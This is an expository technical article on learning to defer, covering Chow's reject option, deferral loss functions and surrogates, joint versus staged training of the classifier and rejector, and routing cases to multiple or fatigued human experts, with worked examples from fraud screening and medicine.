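# Learning to defer: when automated systems should hand decisions to humans

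## The decision to act or defer, and what it costs

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems which decide some cases themselves and pass the others to an expert. The expert is usually a person, but it can be a larger and more expensive model. Engineers first encountered the problem in the 1950s, in machines that read printed characters. It has since come up in medical diagnosis, content moderation and lending, and recently in language-model agents that do office and programming work. Both the system and the expert are sometimes wrong, but the expert's decisions take more time and money.

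A bank that screens payments for fraud might use a model, called the classifier, to estimate how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. The bank can then let the payment through, block it, or hold it for an analyst, who is the expert in this case. The rejector is the component that chooses between the classifier and the analyst. It may be a cut-off on the classifier's score or a separate model trained to make this choice. Handing a payment to the analyst is called a deferral, and the share of payments handled without an analyst is the system's coverage.

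This bank is invented, but the arrangement is common. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) describes fraud detection as a field where algorithms and human experts often work together. It supplies a synthetic dataset with 50 simulated analysts because no public dataset existed for studying deferral in fraud. Analysts can err by blocking an honest customer or by missing a fraud. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) combines an analyst's rates of both errors into one expected cost and compares it with the cost of declining every alert without review. For some combinations of error rates, the analyst's expected cost is higher, and the bank would do better to skip the review.

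Deferral differs from the more familiar arrangement in which a person reviews a machine's output and accepts or overrules it. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) classifies that arrangement as human oversight and distinguishes it from learning to abstain, in which a routing function picks who decides and the chosen party decides alone. Overseeing every prediction takes human attention on every case. Deferral tries to reserve that attention for cases where it is worthwhile, which requires defining what makes it worthwhile.

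### Chow's reject option

The first full account came from C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who was designing machines to read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel. The machine in the 1957 paper has one channel for each possible character and one more for rejection. Each channel uses the signal from the read head to compute the expected loss of its decision, and the machine makes the decision with the smallest expected loss. The designer sets the losses beforehand, with the largest for a misread character, the smallest for a correct reading, and one in between for a rejection.

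If all errors cost the same, and likewise all rejections and all correct readings, the scheme shrinks to one line. Write We, Wr and Wc for the three costs. Chow's 1970 paper has the machine reject a pattern when the probability of its best guess falls below 1 − t, where

t = (Wr − Wc) / (We − Wc).

If the penalty is 100 for an error, 5 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, t is 0.05, and the machine rejects any reading it gives less than a 95% chance of being correct.

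Chow also showed that the overall error rate can never exceed t. At the margin, t is the fraction of additional rejections that prevent an error. With t at 0.05, rejecting another hundred borderline patterns removes about five errors, and the machine would have read the other ninety-five correctly. The first rejections prevent the most errors per rejection, because they fall on patterns where the machine is close to guessing, and each further cut in the error rate takes more rejections than the last. With only two classes, the best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the machine never rejects once t exceeds one half.

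An operator may prefer to fix the number of rejections instead of setting a penalty for each one. The 1957 paper shows that, for a given rejection rate, the machine with the fewest errors again compares its confidence in its best guess with a cut-off, which the designer sets to produce that rate. A limit on reviews therefore works like a penalty on each review. Later researchers call the version with a limit selective classification. It suits a fraud team with fixed hours better than a penalty does, at least until cases arrive unevenly and a queue forms.

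Chow's rule does not cover a second reason to reject. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases in a region of the data where the model cannot reliably recover the right answer, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. A smudged numeral that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous. A payment through a channel that opened last week is novel, and the classifier may assign its answer a high probability without good reason, in which case a cut-off on that probability would let the payment pass.

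### When the expert can be wrong

In Chow's papers, a rejected pattern goes to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". The mathematics represents the person inspecting it only by a fixed penalty, Wr. That is probably close enough for a clerk reading a numeral, but it is a poor description of a doctor or a judge, whose errors are frequent and concentrated in certain kinds of case.

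In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) put the person's errors into the objective and named the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Under a reject option, the model passes those cases to a doctor because it is unsure of them. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, where the doctor is very good, the model should hand over even cases on which it is fairly confident.

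Learning to reject is provably a special case of learning to defer. If the expert's expected loss is the same on every case, we can add it to the penalty for rejecting, and the two training objectives become identical. Deferral therefore goes beyond Chow's problem only when the expert's reliability varies from case to case, not simply because the expert can be wrong.

Madras and colleagues found records of human decisions hard to get, so they tested the idea with a simulated human. Using data on criminal defendants, they trained one classifier to predict reoffending and a second to stand in for the judge, giving the second one fact that the first did not have. For defendants below the average age, they then flipped each of the stand-in's answers with a probability of 30%. This made the stand-in less accurate overall than the first classifier, but the best combinations of the two still did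 better than either alone. The trained rejector sent the stand-in more cases from the older group, where its answers were reliable. A rejector trained by the earlier method gained much less from the same stand-in.

The test favored the method, though, because the model's inputs included the defendant's age, from which the rejector could learn where the simulated judge was weak. A real judge's errors might depend on fatigue or unrecorded details of the case, and a rejector could not learn such a pattern without that information in its inputs.

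### The deferral loss and the threshold

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Let x be what the system sees of a case and y the right answer. The classifier's answer is h(x) and the expert's is m. The rejector r(x) equals 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the expert does. The deferral loss is the average cost of the pair:

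L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓexp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

The symbol 1{…} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each case contributes ℓ if the classifier answers and ℓexp if the expert does. Setting ℓexp to a constant reduces the problem to Chow's. The jump between 0 and 1 makes the loss hard to minimise directly, so practical methods train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

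The best rejector follows from comparing the two costs one case at a time. Suppose every wrong decision costs K, whoever makes it, and every use of the expert costs c on top. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier is right on a case that looks like x, and q(x) the probability that the expert is wrong on it. Acting has an expected cost of K(1 − p(x)). Deferring has an expected cost of c + K·q(x). Deferral is cheaper when

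K(1 − p(x)) > c + K·q(x),

and dividing by K and rearranging gives

p(x) < 1 − c/K − q(x).

If review is free, c is zero and the rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag prove the rule in this form.

If an error costs 100, a review costs 5, and the classifier has a 90% chance of being right about a payment, then acting on its prediction has an expected cost of 10.

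| Expert's error rate on such cases | Expected cost of deferring | Defer when p is below | Payment with p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.95 | defer |
| 4% | 9 | 0.91 | defer, for a saving of 1 |
| 12% | 17 | 0.83 | act |

Most of the saving is gone by the second row, where the expert is still right 96% of the time. The bank also needs the analyst's error rate on cases like this payment, which can be very different from the average over all payments. Payments that confuse the classifier may well confuse people too. If an analyst errs on 2% of payments overall but 12% of the confusing ones, a bank that uses the average will set its threshold at 0.93 and lose money on many of the reviews it orders.

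The expert may have information that the system lacks, for example because an analyst can telephone the customer. The quantity q(x) averages over the possible results of such calls. A rejector can learn that analysts do well on certain kinds of payment, but it has to decide whether to defer before the call is made.

In practice, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same, so the system must compare the cost of deferring with that of the cheaper automated action. Suppose a missed fraud costs 100, blocking an honest customer costs 20, and review costs 5, and assume for simplicity that the analyst is never wrong. If the probability of fraud is f, letting the payment through has an expected cost of 100f and blocking it has an expected cost of 20(1 − f). Both exceed 5 only when f is between 0.05 and 0.75, so the bank should defer only in that range. Below it, the bank should let the payment through,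 and above it, the bank should block the payment without review. The range narrows if the analyst makes mistakes and disappears if review is expensive enough.

### When the stated probabilities are off

These calculations use p and q, which no one observes, so the system has to rely on estimates. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of all the payments it classifies with 90% confidence, it gets nine in ten right.

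Suppose the classifier reports a confidence of 0.96 on a batch of payments but is right on 90% of them. With a perfect expert and a threshold of 0.95, the system acts, at an expected cost of 10 per payment, when review would have cost 5. An underconfident classifier wastes money by deferring when it should act. If it reports 0.90 and is right 98% of the time, the bank pays 5 for review to avoid an expected loss of 2. An error in the estimate is harmless if it doesn't move the estimate across the threshold, as when the classifier reports 0.99 and the true probability is 0.97.

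*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed using a separate threshold for each class. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) consider a language model whose confidence is off by a constant amount. This bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction, and they prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

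Their model counts the human's preference as the right answer, so the human cannot be wrong. The best threshold is then 1 − c/K, the same as in Chow's rule. If the expert can err, the system also needs a sound estimate of the expert's error rate, q. A bank that believes its analysts err on 4% of a class of payments when they actually err on 12% will defer every payment where the classifier's confidence is below 0.91, when the threshold should be 0.83. Reviewing the payments between those two thresholds leaves the bank worse off. The analysts' error rate is usually harder to estimate than the classifier's, because the bank has the classifier's answer on every payment and an analyst's on only a few.

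### One decision, or one step among many

In the cases so far, the bank's decision about one payment does not affect the next. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending messages. It may take hundreds of actions toward one goal, and unlike the bank's decisions, each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next. Here, escalation means deferring in the middle of such a task by asking a question, requesting approval, or giving up control. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that every action an agent takes includes an implicit choice not to escalate, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

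The inequality still applies at each step, but its terms are harder to estimate. The error cost K now includes everything that follows from the mistake. For a badly worded search that the agent notices and repeats, K might be less than 5, the review cost of a question, so the agent should never ask about it. In the same hour, the agent might consider deleting the only copy of a customer database, where K might be 5,000 and the threshold with a perfect expert is 0.999. K also depends on later steps, because an error does less damage if a subsequent check would catch it. The review cost c varies too, because waiting for an answer may delay all the work that follows. Deciding whether the agent or a human should control each step therefore requires looking ahead over the rest of the task.

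Different kinds of evidence show different things about how well these methods work. Proofs establish what follows from given costs and error rates, but not whether anyone can measure them. Researchers can use recorded human decisions to calculate what a rejector would have saved, but the people in those records were not responding to cases a machine had selected as hard. Trials with robots and language-model agents involve sequences of actions and can show whether a system asks for help at a useful moment. They reveal little about a busy person if the helper is a script that answers at once and correctly. Experiments on people can isolate how someone's judgement changes when a machine hands over a case, though the sessions are usually short and the stakes low. Records from hospitals, child-welfare offices, driverless-car fleets and commercial agents capture real consequences and workloads,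 but they seldom contain the outcome that a different rule would have produced.

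## Theory: training the classifier and the rejector together

The threshold rule assumes a fixed classifier. A team that builds its own classifier can also decide which cases it should be accurate on, and the best choice depends on who will receive the deferred cases.

Suppose 60% of cases are type A and 40% are type B. The expert is right on 95% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases. The classifier is a simple model that can reach 95% accuracy on either type, but only by dropping to 60% on the other. Deferring to the expert carries no penalty, and the rejector can distinguish cases only by type.

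If the team trains the classifier on its own, it gets the highest average accuracy by fitting the classifier to type A (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 81%, against 74% for type B). The classifier is then as accurate as the expert on each type, so the pair scores 81% however the rejector divides the work. If the team trains the classifier and the rejector together, it fits the classifier to B and sends A to the expert, and the pair scores 95%.

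Mozannar and Sontag give a geometric version, in which the expert is always right on the larger of two groups and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. A boundary fitted to all the data will probably fail to separate the answers in either group. If the system instead sends the larger group to the expert and fits the boundary to the smaller group alone, it does as well as any system could.

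Both examples depend on the classifier being limited. Let η_y(x) be the probability that y is the right answer for a case that looks like x, and let a(x) be the probability that the expert is right on it, so that a(x) = 1 − q(x). With no restriction on either function, the pair with the fewest errors is

h*(x) = the answer y with the largest η_y(x),

r*(x) = 1 if a(x) ≥ max_y η_y(x), and 0 otherwise.

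This is the Bayes-optimal pair, meaning the best possible given the information in x. The second line is the threshold rule for free reviews, and only that line contains the expert's accuracy. If the team could fit any function, knowing the expert's accuracy would change which cases it deferred but not which classifier it wanted. For instance, joint training would add nothing if the model reached 95% on both types.

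### The softmax surrogate

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate for the deferral loss treats deferral as one more possible answer. For a task with K answers, the model produces K + 1 scores: g_1 to g_K for the answers and g_⊥ for deferral. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

s_i(x) = exp(g_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x)).

For a recorded case with right answer y and expert's answer m, the surrogate loss is

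L_CE = −log s_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log s_⊥(x).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, which falls as the share on the right answer rises. The second term applies only when the expert was right, and it falls as the share on deferral rises. Because the shares have a fixed total, lowering one term can raise the other. Putting any share on deferral does not help reduce the loss when the expert was wrong. After training, the system chooses the option with the highest score. An existing network needs only one extra output and the new loss.

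A surrogate is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data, over all possible functions, also minimises the true deferral loss. To see why this one is, fix x and average the loss over the possible right answers and the expert's possible replies:

−Σ_y η_y(x) · log s_y(x) − a(x) · log s_⊥(x).

The weights on the logarithms add up to 1 + a(x). Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best shares are proportional to the weights:

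s_y(x) = η_y(x) / (1 + a(x)) and s_⊥(x) = a(x) / (1 + a(x)).

All the shares have the same divisor, so they are in the same order as the probabilities. Deferral therefore has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable answer. With three answers at probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the answers and 0.44 for deferral, so the system defers.

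### Estimating the expert's accuracy

The order of the scores is enough for choosing between acting and deferring. But a bank that wants to know how much risk remains after a deferral, or whose review cost changes from month to month, needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy itself. Rearranging the formula for s_⊥ gives one:

a(x) = s_⊥(x) / (1 − s_⊥(x)).

At the minimum of the loss, the share on deferral, s_⊥, is at most one half, because accuracy can't exceed 1. But the softmax function can output a larger share, such as 0.6, which would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time.

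Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated an expert who was right on 75% of images from five classes and 20% from the rest. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they rounded those values down to 1, the estimates still differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

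They illustrate the problem with a perfect expert and a classifier that cannot tell two answers apart. The loss is lowest when each answer gets a share of 0.25 and deferral gets 0.5. Shares of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 lead to the same correct decision, to defer, and seem to describe the situation more naturally, but they imply an expert accuracy of 900%. The consistency proof does not cover a network whose training ends near such a point, though the network's decisions may still be fine.

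Verma and Nalisnick's remedy, called one-vs-all, drops the shared total and treats each score as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. Write σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is

L_OvA = −log σ(g_y) − Σ_{y′≠y} log(1 − σ(g_{y′})) − 1{m = y} · log σ(g_⊥) − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − σ(g_⊥)).

The first two terms train each answer's score to predict whether that answer is right. The last two train g_⊥ to predict whether the expert is right, so σ(g_⊥) estimates a(x) directly. In the same simulation, the average calibration error fell to 3.01 points. The loss is also consistent, and in Verma and Nalisnick's experiments it was about as accurate as the softmax version or better. However, the estimated probabilities of the different answers no longer add up to 1, so only the top answer's probability is usable. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers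 may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

### When the model class is limited

Both consistency proofs assume that the model can be any function, but the classifier for types A and B is much more restricted. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and each candidate classifier is given the scores that minimise the loss. The softmax loss then averages 1.62 with the classifier fitted to A and 1.72 with the one fitted to B. Minimising the loss therefore selects the classifier fitted to A and returns the team to 81%, even though it trains the classifier and the rejector together.

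This happens because the first term of the loss still penalizes the classifier for missing the right answer on type A cases that the expert will handle. The one-vs-all loss has the same defect, but more severely. Its terms for the answers do not involve the expert at all, so joint training produces the same classifier as separate training unless the classifier and the rejector share some layers of a network.

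Mozannar and Sontag allow the first term to be weighted in cases where the expert was right. With a low weight, training puts more emphasis on the cases the expert got wrong, which in the example are mostly of type B. But the team has to find a good weight by trial and error, and the loss is consistent only when the weight is 1.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, changed the loss itself:

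L_RS = −2 log( s_y(x) + 1{m = y} · s_⊥(x) ).

When the expert is right, the loss treats a share on deferral the same as a share on the right answer, so it can approach zero on a case the classifier cannot solve. With types A and B, if the classifier and the expert err independently, the loss averages 0.62 for the classifier fitted to A and 0.39 for the one fitted to B, so minimising it gives the 95% pair.

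The loss has a property called realizable consistency. If some classifier and rejector in the model class together make no errors, minimising the loss within that class finds such a pair. The proof covers classes in which multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class, which includes linear models and many neural networks. It does not cover the usual situation, in which every pair makes some errors.

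Finding the minimum is a separate difficulty. Mozannar and colleagues studied linear classifiers and linear rejectors, which each split the data with a flat boundary. Linear programming quickly finds an error-free linear classifier whenever one exists. But they prove that when the classifier can defer, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate even slightly below 50%, even when an error-free pair of classifier and rejector exists. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

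The argument uses an expert who always answers 0. The classifier and rejector together then output 1 only where the rejector keeps the case and the classifier outputs 1. This region is the overlap of two half-spaces, and learning such an overlap from examples was already known to be hard. The result concerns the worst case, and gradient descent on the new loss reached zero training error on the paper's synthetic data. The result still rules out a convex surrogate that always works for linear pairs, because convex losses are easy to minimise.

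For problems of moderate size, they also give an exact method, a mixed-integer linear program. It assigns two yes-or-no variables to each training case, one for whether the classifier errs and one for whether the rejector defers, and a commercial solver searches for the combination with the fewest errors. The program can also include a limit on deferrals as a constraint. On 1,000 synthetic cases where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact method had a test error of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method, the softmax loss, 21.4%. The exact method's error was still almost four percentage points above the best possible rate, so exact optimisation does not make up for a small dataset.

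*Who Should Predict?* left open whether a single loss could be both consistent in the original sense and realizable-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) answered this for one expert with a new family of losses, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the result to several. With one expert, a member of the family is

L_MAE = 1 − s_y(x) − 1{m = y} · s_⊥(x).

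The average loss at a given x is 1 − Σ_y η_y(x)·s_y(x) − a(x)·s_⊥(x). It is smallest when the option most likely to be right gets the entire share, which is the Bayes-optimal decision. For a limited classifier whose scores can grow without bound, the lowest attainable loss approaches the error rate of the pair, which is 0.19 for the classifier fitted to A and 0.05 for B.

Mao and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee, called an H-consistency bound, which limits how far the deferral loss can be from its best value, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own. The bound applies to the chosen class of models, H, but it contains a correction term that may remain above zero even when an error-free classifier and rejector pair exists, so realizable consistency needs its own proof.

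L_MAE provides these guarantees but not usable probability estimates. At its minimum, it assigns all the probability to one option, so the scores no longer show whether the expert is right 70% or 99% of the time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the loss. A bank with a stable review cost might not need those estimates, but one that reprices its analysts' time every week would have to retrain.

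### How much separate training can cost

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measured the possible loss from staged training, in which the team first fits the classifier for average accuracy and then fits a rejector to it. Their result uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is: the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Write d_H for the classifier's VC dimension and d_R for the rejector's. With two possible answers, some combination of data and expert makes staged training worse than joint training by at least

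1 / (d_H + 1).

A linear classifier with nine inputs has a VC dimension of 10, so in the worst case separate training does at least nine percentage points worse than joint training. With well-chosen classes of the same flexibility, this gap is at most d_R / d_H. Both bounds shrink toward zero as the classifier becomes much more flexible than the rejector. This agrees with the Bayes-optimal pair, where the classifier does not depend on the expert.

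The comparison so far assumes unlimited data. In practice, a hospital might have 100,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, of which a newly hired radiologist has read only 1,000. Joint training needs the radiologist's answer on every case, so it can use only those 1,000. Staged training can fit the classifier on the other 99,000 and keep the 1,000 for the rejector. Charusaie and colleagues prove that this can give a better guarantee on the final error if the class of models contains the best possible classifier.

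That condition fails for types A and B, where more data without expert labels would only make the team more certain to fit A. Staged training is attractive when the classifier is flexible and expert answers are scarce, and joint training is attractive when the classifier is limited and expert answers are plentiful. When the classifier is limited and expert answers are scarce, the theory does not settle whether staged or joint training would produce the larger error.

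### Fitting a rejector to a finished classifier

Joint training has a further weakness when human review carries a penalty. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each option by how far its penalty falls below the largest penalty for that case. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and a review has a penalty of c. When the expert is wrong, deferral has the largest penalty, 1 + c, so the right answer gets a weight of 1 + c and every wrong answer gets a weight of c.

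With 100 possible answers and c = 0.05, the 99 wrong answers have a combined weight of 4.95, against 1.05 for the right one. On those cases, training pushes the classifier to give the right answer a share of only 17.5%. That is still the largest single share, so the consistency proof holds, but with limited data the classifier can easily rank a wrong answer first. This is a form of underfitting, in which the model fails to learn patterns in the data.

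Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, identified this underfitting and proposed to avoid it by training in two steps. They first train the classifier in the ordinary way, then keep it fixed while they train a deferral function to predict when the classifier's probability of error exceeds the cost of using the expert.

A rejector fitted in this way can be the best one for its classifier, because the threshold rule holds for any fixed classifier, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. But a team that works this way gives up the chance to choose a more useful classifier. With the classifier fitted to A, no rejector that sees only the type of case can do better than 81%.

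The job is simpler still with a single expert and free reviews. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that if the classifier and the expert are both right or both wrong on a case, choosing between them doesn't affect the error. The team can discard those cases and use any standard method to train a two-way classifier on the rest to predict which of the two is right. But if both are right or both are wrong on 9,000 of 10,000 recorded cases, the rejector has only 1,000 to learn from. Once reviews cost something, the discarded cases matter again, because deferring one of them adds the review cost c without changing the error.

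Deferring whenever the classifier's confidence is low is a shortcut that requires no expert data. Soen and colleagues note that this kind of rule can fail when the expert is a specialist or when the data change after training. With the classifier fitted to type A, the rule would send type B cases to an expert who is no better at them.

Soen and colleagues' method reweights the data toward cases where the classifier's loss is low, then does the same for the expert. It defers a case if the ratio of its expert weight to its classifier weight exceeds a cut-off. In one form of the method, each weight is proportional to exp(−expected loss/γ), where γ controls how strongly the reweighting departs from the original data. The ratio then depends only on the difference between the expected losses, so the cut-off reproduces the threshold rule. Moving the cut-off changes the deferral rate without retraining.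 Soen and colleagues report results competitive with common alternatives and steadier performance when they corrupted the data.

Two-stage training has its own consistency guarantees. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) bounds the error of the whole system using the errors of the two stages. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a rejector that chooses among fixed experts. If no decision has a cost above C and the surrogate is within u of its minimum, the expected cost is within 2√(C·u) of the best possible. With C = 1, a surrogate within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees only that the expected cost is within 0.2 of the best possible. Reducing that gap to 0.02 would require a surrogate within 0.0001. The bound shows that better training eventually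 leads to good decisions, but it guarantees little at realistic levels of training error.

The same paper shows that combining separately designed parts can lead to the wrong choice. Its system chooses an expert and also decides whether to buy that expert extra information. Suppose the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But if a designer multiplies a standard exponential loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the information, minimising the product selects the second expert. This happens because the 0.90 counts against the first expert, even though the system would never use that option.

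### Choosing between joint and separate training

Recent work on joint losses has made separate training look better for large models. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that underfitting occurs even when reviews are free if a system has several experts, because the divisor in the softmax solution becomes 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they added simulated experts on different dog breeds. As the pool grew, it became more capable, but the accuracy of the classifier and of the whole system fell.

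Liu and colleagues respond with a loss that rewards only one correct expert per case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* goes further, giving the classifier its own softmax and each expert a separate yes-or-no output. In the paper's experiments, this was the only method that remained stable as the number of experts grew. But its loss adds a term for the classifier to one for the experts, so if the two share no layers, training them together is the same as training them separately. This separation fixes the underfitting but also removes the specialisation that produced the 95% pair.

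Giving up joint training loses little when the classifier is a large pretrained model. Such a model is flexible enough that the worst-case gap in Charusaie and colleagues' bound is negligible, and Soen and colleagues note that retraining one can be prohibitively expensive. A company that uses a language model through another firm's interface can only fit a rejector to the model's outputs.

Joint training remains the better choice for a small model with plenty of expert decisions to learn from. It can also matter when a team freezes a large network and trains only its last layer, a common practice that *Who Should Predict?* gives as one reason to study linear models. That last layer is a linear classifier and may have to choose between A and B. The available losses for this situation are imperfect because consistent surrogates can lead to suboptimal systems when no error-free pair exists,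 a problem that Montreuil (2026) still lists as unsolved in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*.

A jointly trained classifier also depends on its expert staying available and unchanged. Suppose the expert in the example leaves, and the replacement is right on 60% of type A and 95% of type B. The table gives each system's accuracy after the team fits a new rejector but keeps the old classifier.

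| Situation | Classifier fitted to A (trained alone) | Classifier fitted to B (trained jointly) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 81% | 95% |
| No expert available | 81% | 74% |
| Replacement expert | 95% | 74% |

As a partial safeguard, Mozannar and colleagues mix their loss with ordinary cross-entropy, so that the classifier keeps learning from cases the expert will normally handle. Giving cross-entropy more weight makes the classifier more useful when the expert is absent, but less specialised when the expert is present. The mixed loss is no longer realizable-consistent. They choose the weight and the rejector's cut-off by testing accuracy on held-out data. Those data include the original expert's answer to every case, so the test does not measure how the system would perform without that expert.

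## Theory: fallible, overloaded and slow experts

The losses in the previous section assume a single expert who is always available, is equally accurate all day, and answers immediately. Few workplaces have such an expert. Dropping these assumptions changes what information the rejector needs. If experts get tired or build up a backlog, deferring one case also reduces the value of deferring the next.

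### Several experts, including new ones

Suppose a system can choose among several experts. For a case with features x, let p(x) be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right, and a_j(x) the probability that expert j is right. If reviews are free, the classifier should decide the case if p(x) is higher than every a_j(x). Otherwise, the case should go to the expert with the highest a_j(x). *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra et al., 2024) states the rule in this form. If expert j charges c_j per review and an error costs K, the system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is K(1 − p(x)) for the classifier and c_j + K(1 − a_j(x)) for expert j.

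For example, suppose an error costs 100, a junior analyst costs 5 per review, and a senior analyst costs 12. The senior errs on 2% of all payments, so the expected cost of using the senior is always 14. The junior errs on 4% of routine payments and 12% of confusing ones, for expected costs of 9 and 17. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on both kinds, its expected cost is 20, so routine payments should go to the junior and confusing ones to the senior.

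Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the softmax and one-vs-all losses to this setting by giving each expert a separate deferral score. With the softmax version, the estimate of expert j's accuracy is

a_j(x) = s_j(x) / (1 − Σ_k s_k(x)),

where s_j is the share on deferring to expert j and the sum runs over all the experts. A mistaken share for one analyst therefore distorts the estimates for all the others. The one-vs-all version estimates each expert's accuracy from that expert's own score.

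A radiologist who joins the hospital after the system was trained has no deferral score in either version. Tailor and colleagues solve this by giving the rejector a description of whoever is on duty. The description comes from a context set, a small number of cases with known answers that the new expert has also answered, perhaps before a shift. One variant fine-tunes the rejector on these cases. Another uses a network that summarises the whole set and can give more weight to cases resembling the current one. The rejector can then still send fracture cases to a radiologist who is poor overall but good at spotting fractures.

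A simpler approach is to train the rejector on the average expert. Tailor and colleagues compared this with using context sets in a simulation with three experts, who were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases. The rejector trained on the average deferred the same cases whichever expert was available, which was too many for the worst expert and too few for the best. The rejector with context sets never deferred to the worst expert, and it deferred to the best one on every case where the classifier could do no better than chance. In further tests with simulated experts, on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, context sets helped most when the experts had different specialities.

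In the photograph test, the context set contained 50 cases from ten classes, or about five per class. An expert who is right on 80% of a class will get all five right about a third of the time and at least two wrong about a quarter of the time. A short warm-up can therefore identify a specialist, but it gives only a rough estimate of their accuracy.

### Fatigue

A warm-up describes the expert only at the start of the shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model how accuracy changes during it. Their method, called FALCON, counts the cases the expert has handled in the current session. The count, ρ, goes up by one with each deferral and stays the same when the classifier decides. In their simulation, the expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

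a(ρ) = a_base + (a_peak − a_base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − ρ_mid))).

Here ρ_mid is the count at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its lowest level, and k sets how steeply it falls. In a session of 100 cases, one of the paper's example curves starts at 90%, reaches almost 100% after five deferrals, falls to about 85% by the 38th, and levels off near 70%.

With an expert like this, the threshold rule can make the wrong choice even if the rejector uses correct figures for the current accuracy of the expert and the classifier. Suppose the expert has a 90% chance of being right about a case and the classifier has an 80% chance. Deferring gains 0.1 correct answers on average. But if the extra work lowers the expert's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on each of the next 50 deferred cases, deferring also loses 0.15 correct answers, so the classifier should keep the case.

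Zhang and colleagues therefore treat deferral as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which each action affects the state for the next decision. The state consists of the current case and the workload count. They also constrain the share of cases the expert receives. During training, a penalty on deferral grows when the system defers too often, and a second penalty grows when it defers too rarely. For example, they set the limits on deferral at 55% and 65% to have the classifier handle about 40% of cases.

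They tested FALCON on four image collections with simulated experts whose fatigue curves varied between sessions. They scored each method by its average accuracy across all levels of coverage. FALCON scored highest on every collection, by 0.9 to 3 points. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, they also trained and tested each method on one fatigue pattern at a time.

| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best other method |
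|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's lead grows as fatigue increases, which suggests that the lead comes from tracking the expert's condition. When FALCON was trained on a broad mix of fatigue patterns instead of the one used in the test, its score fell by less than a point. It also beat the other methods when the simulated expert followed a published record of radiologists reading mammograms, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

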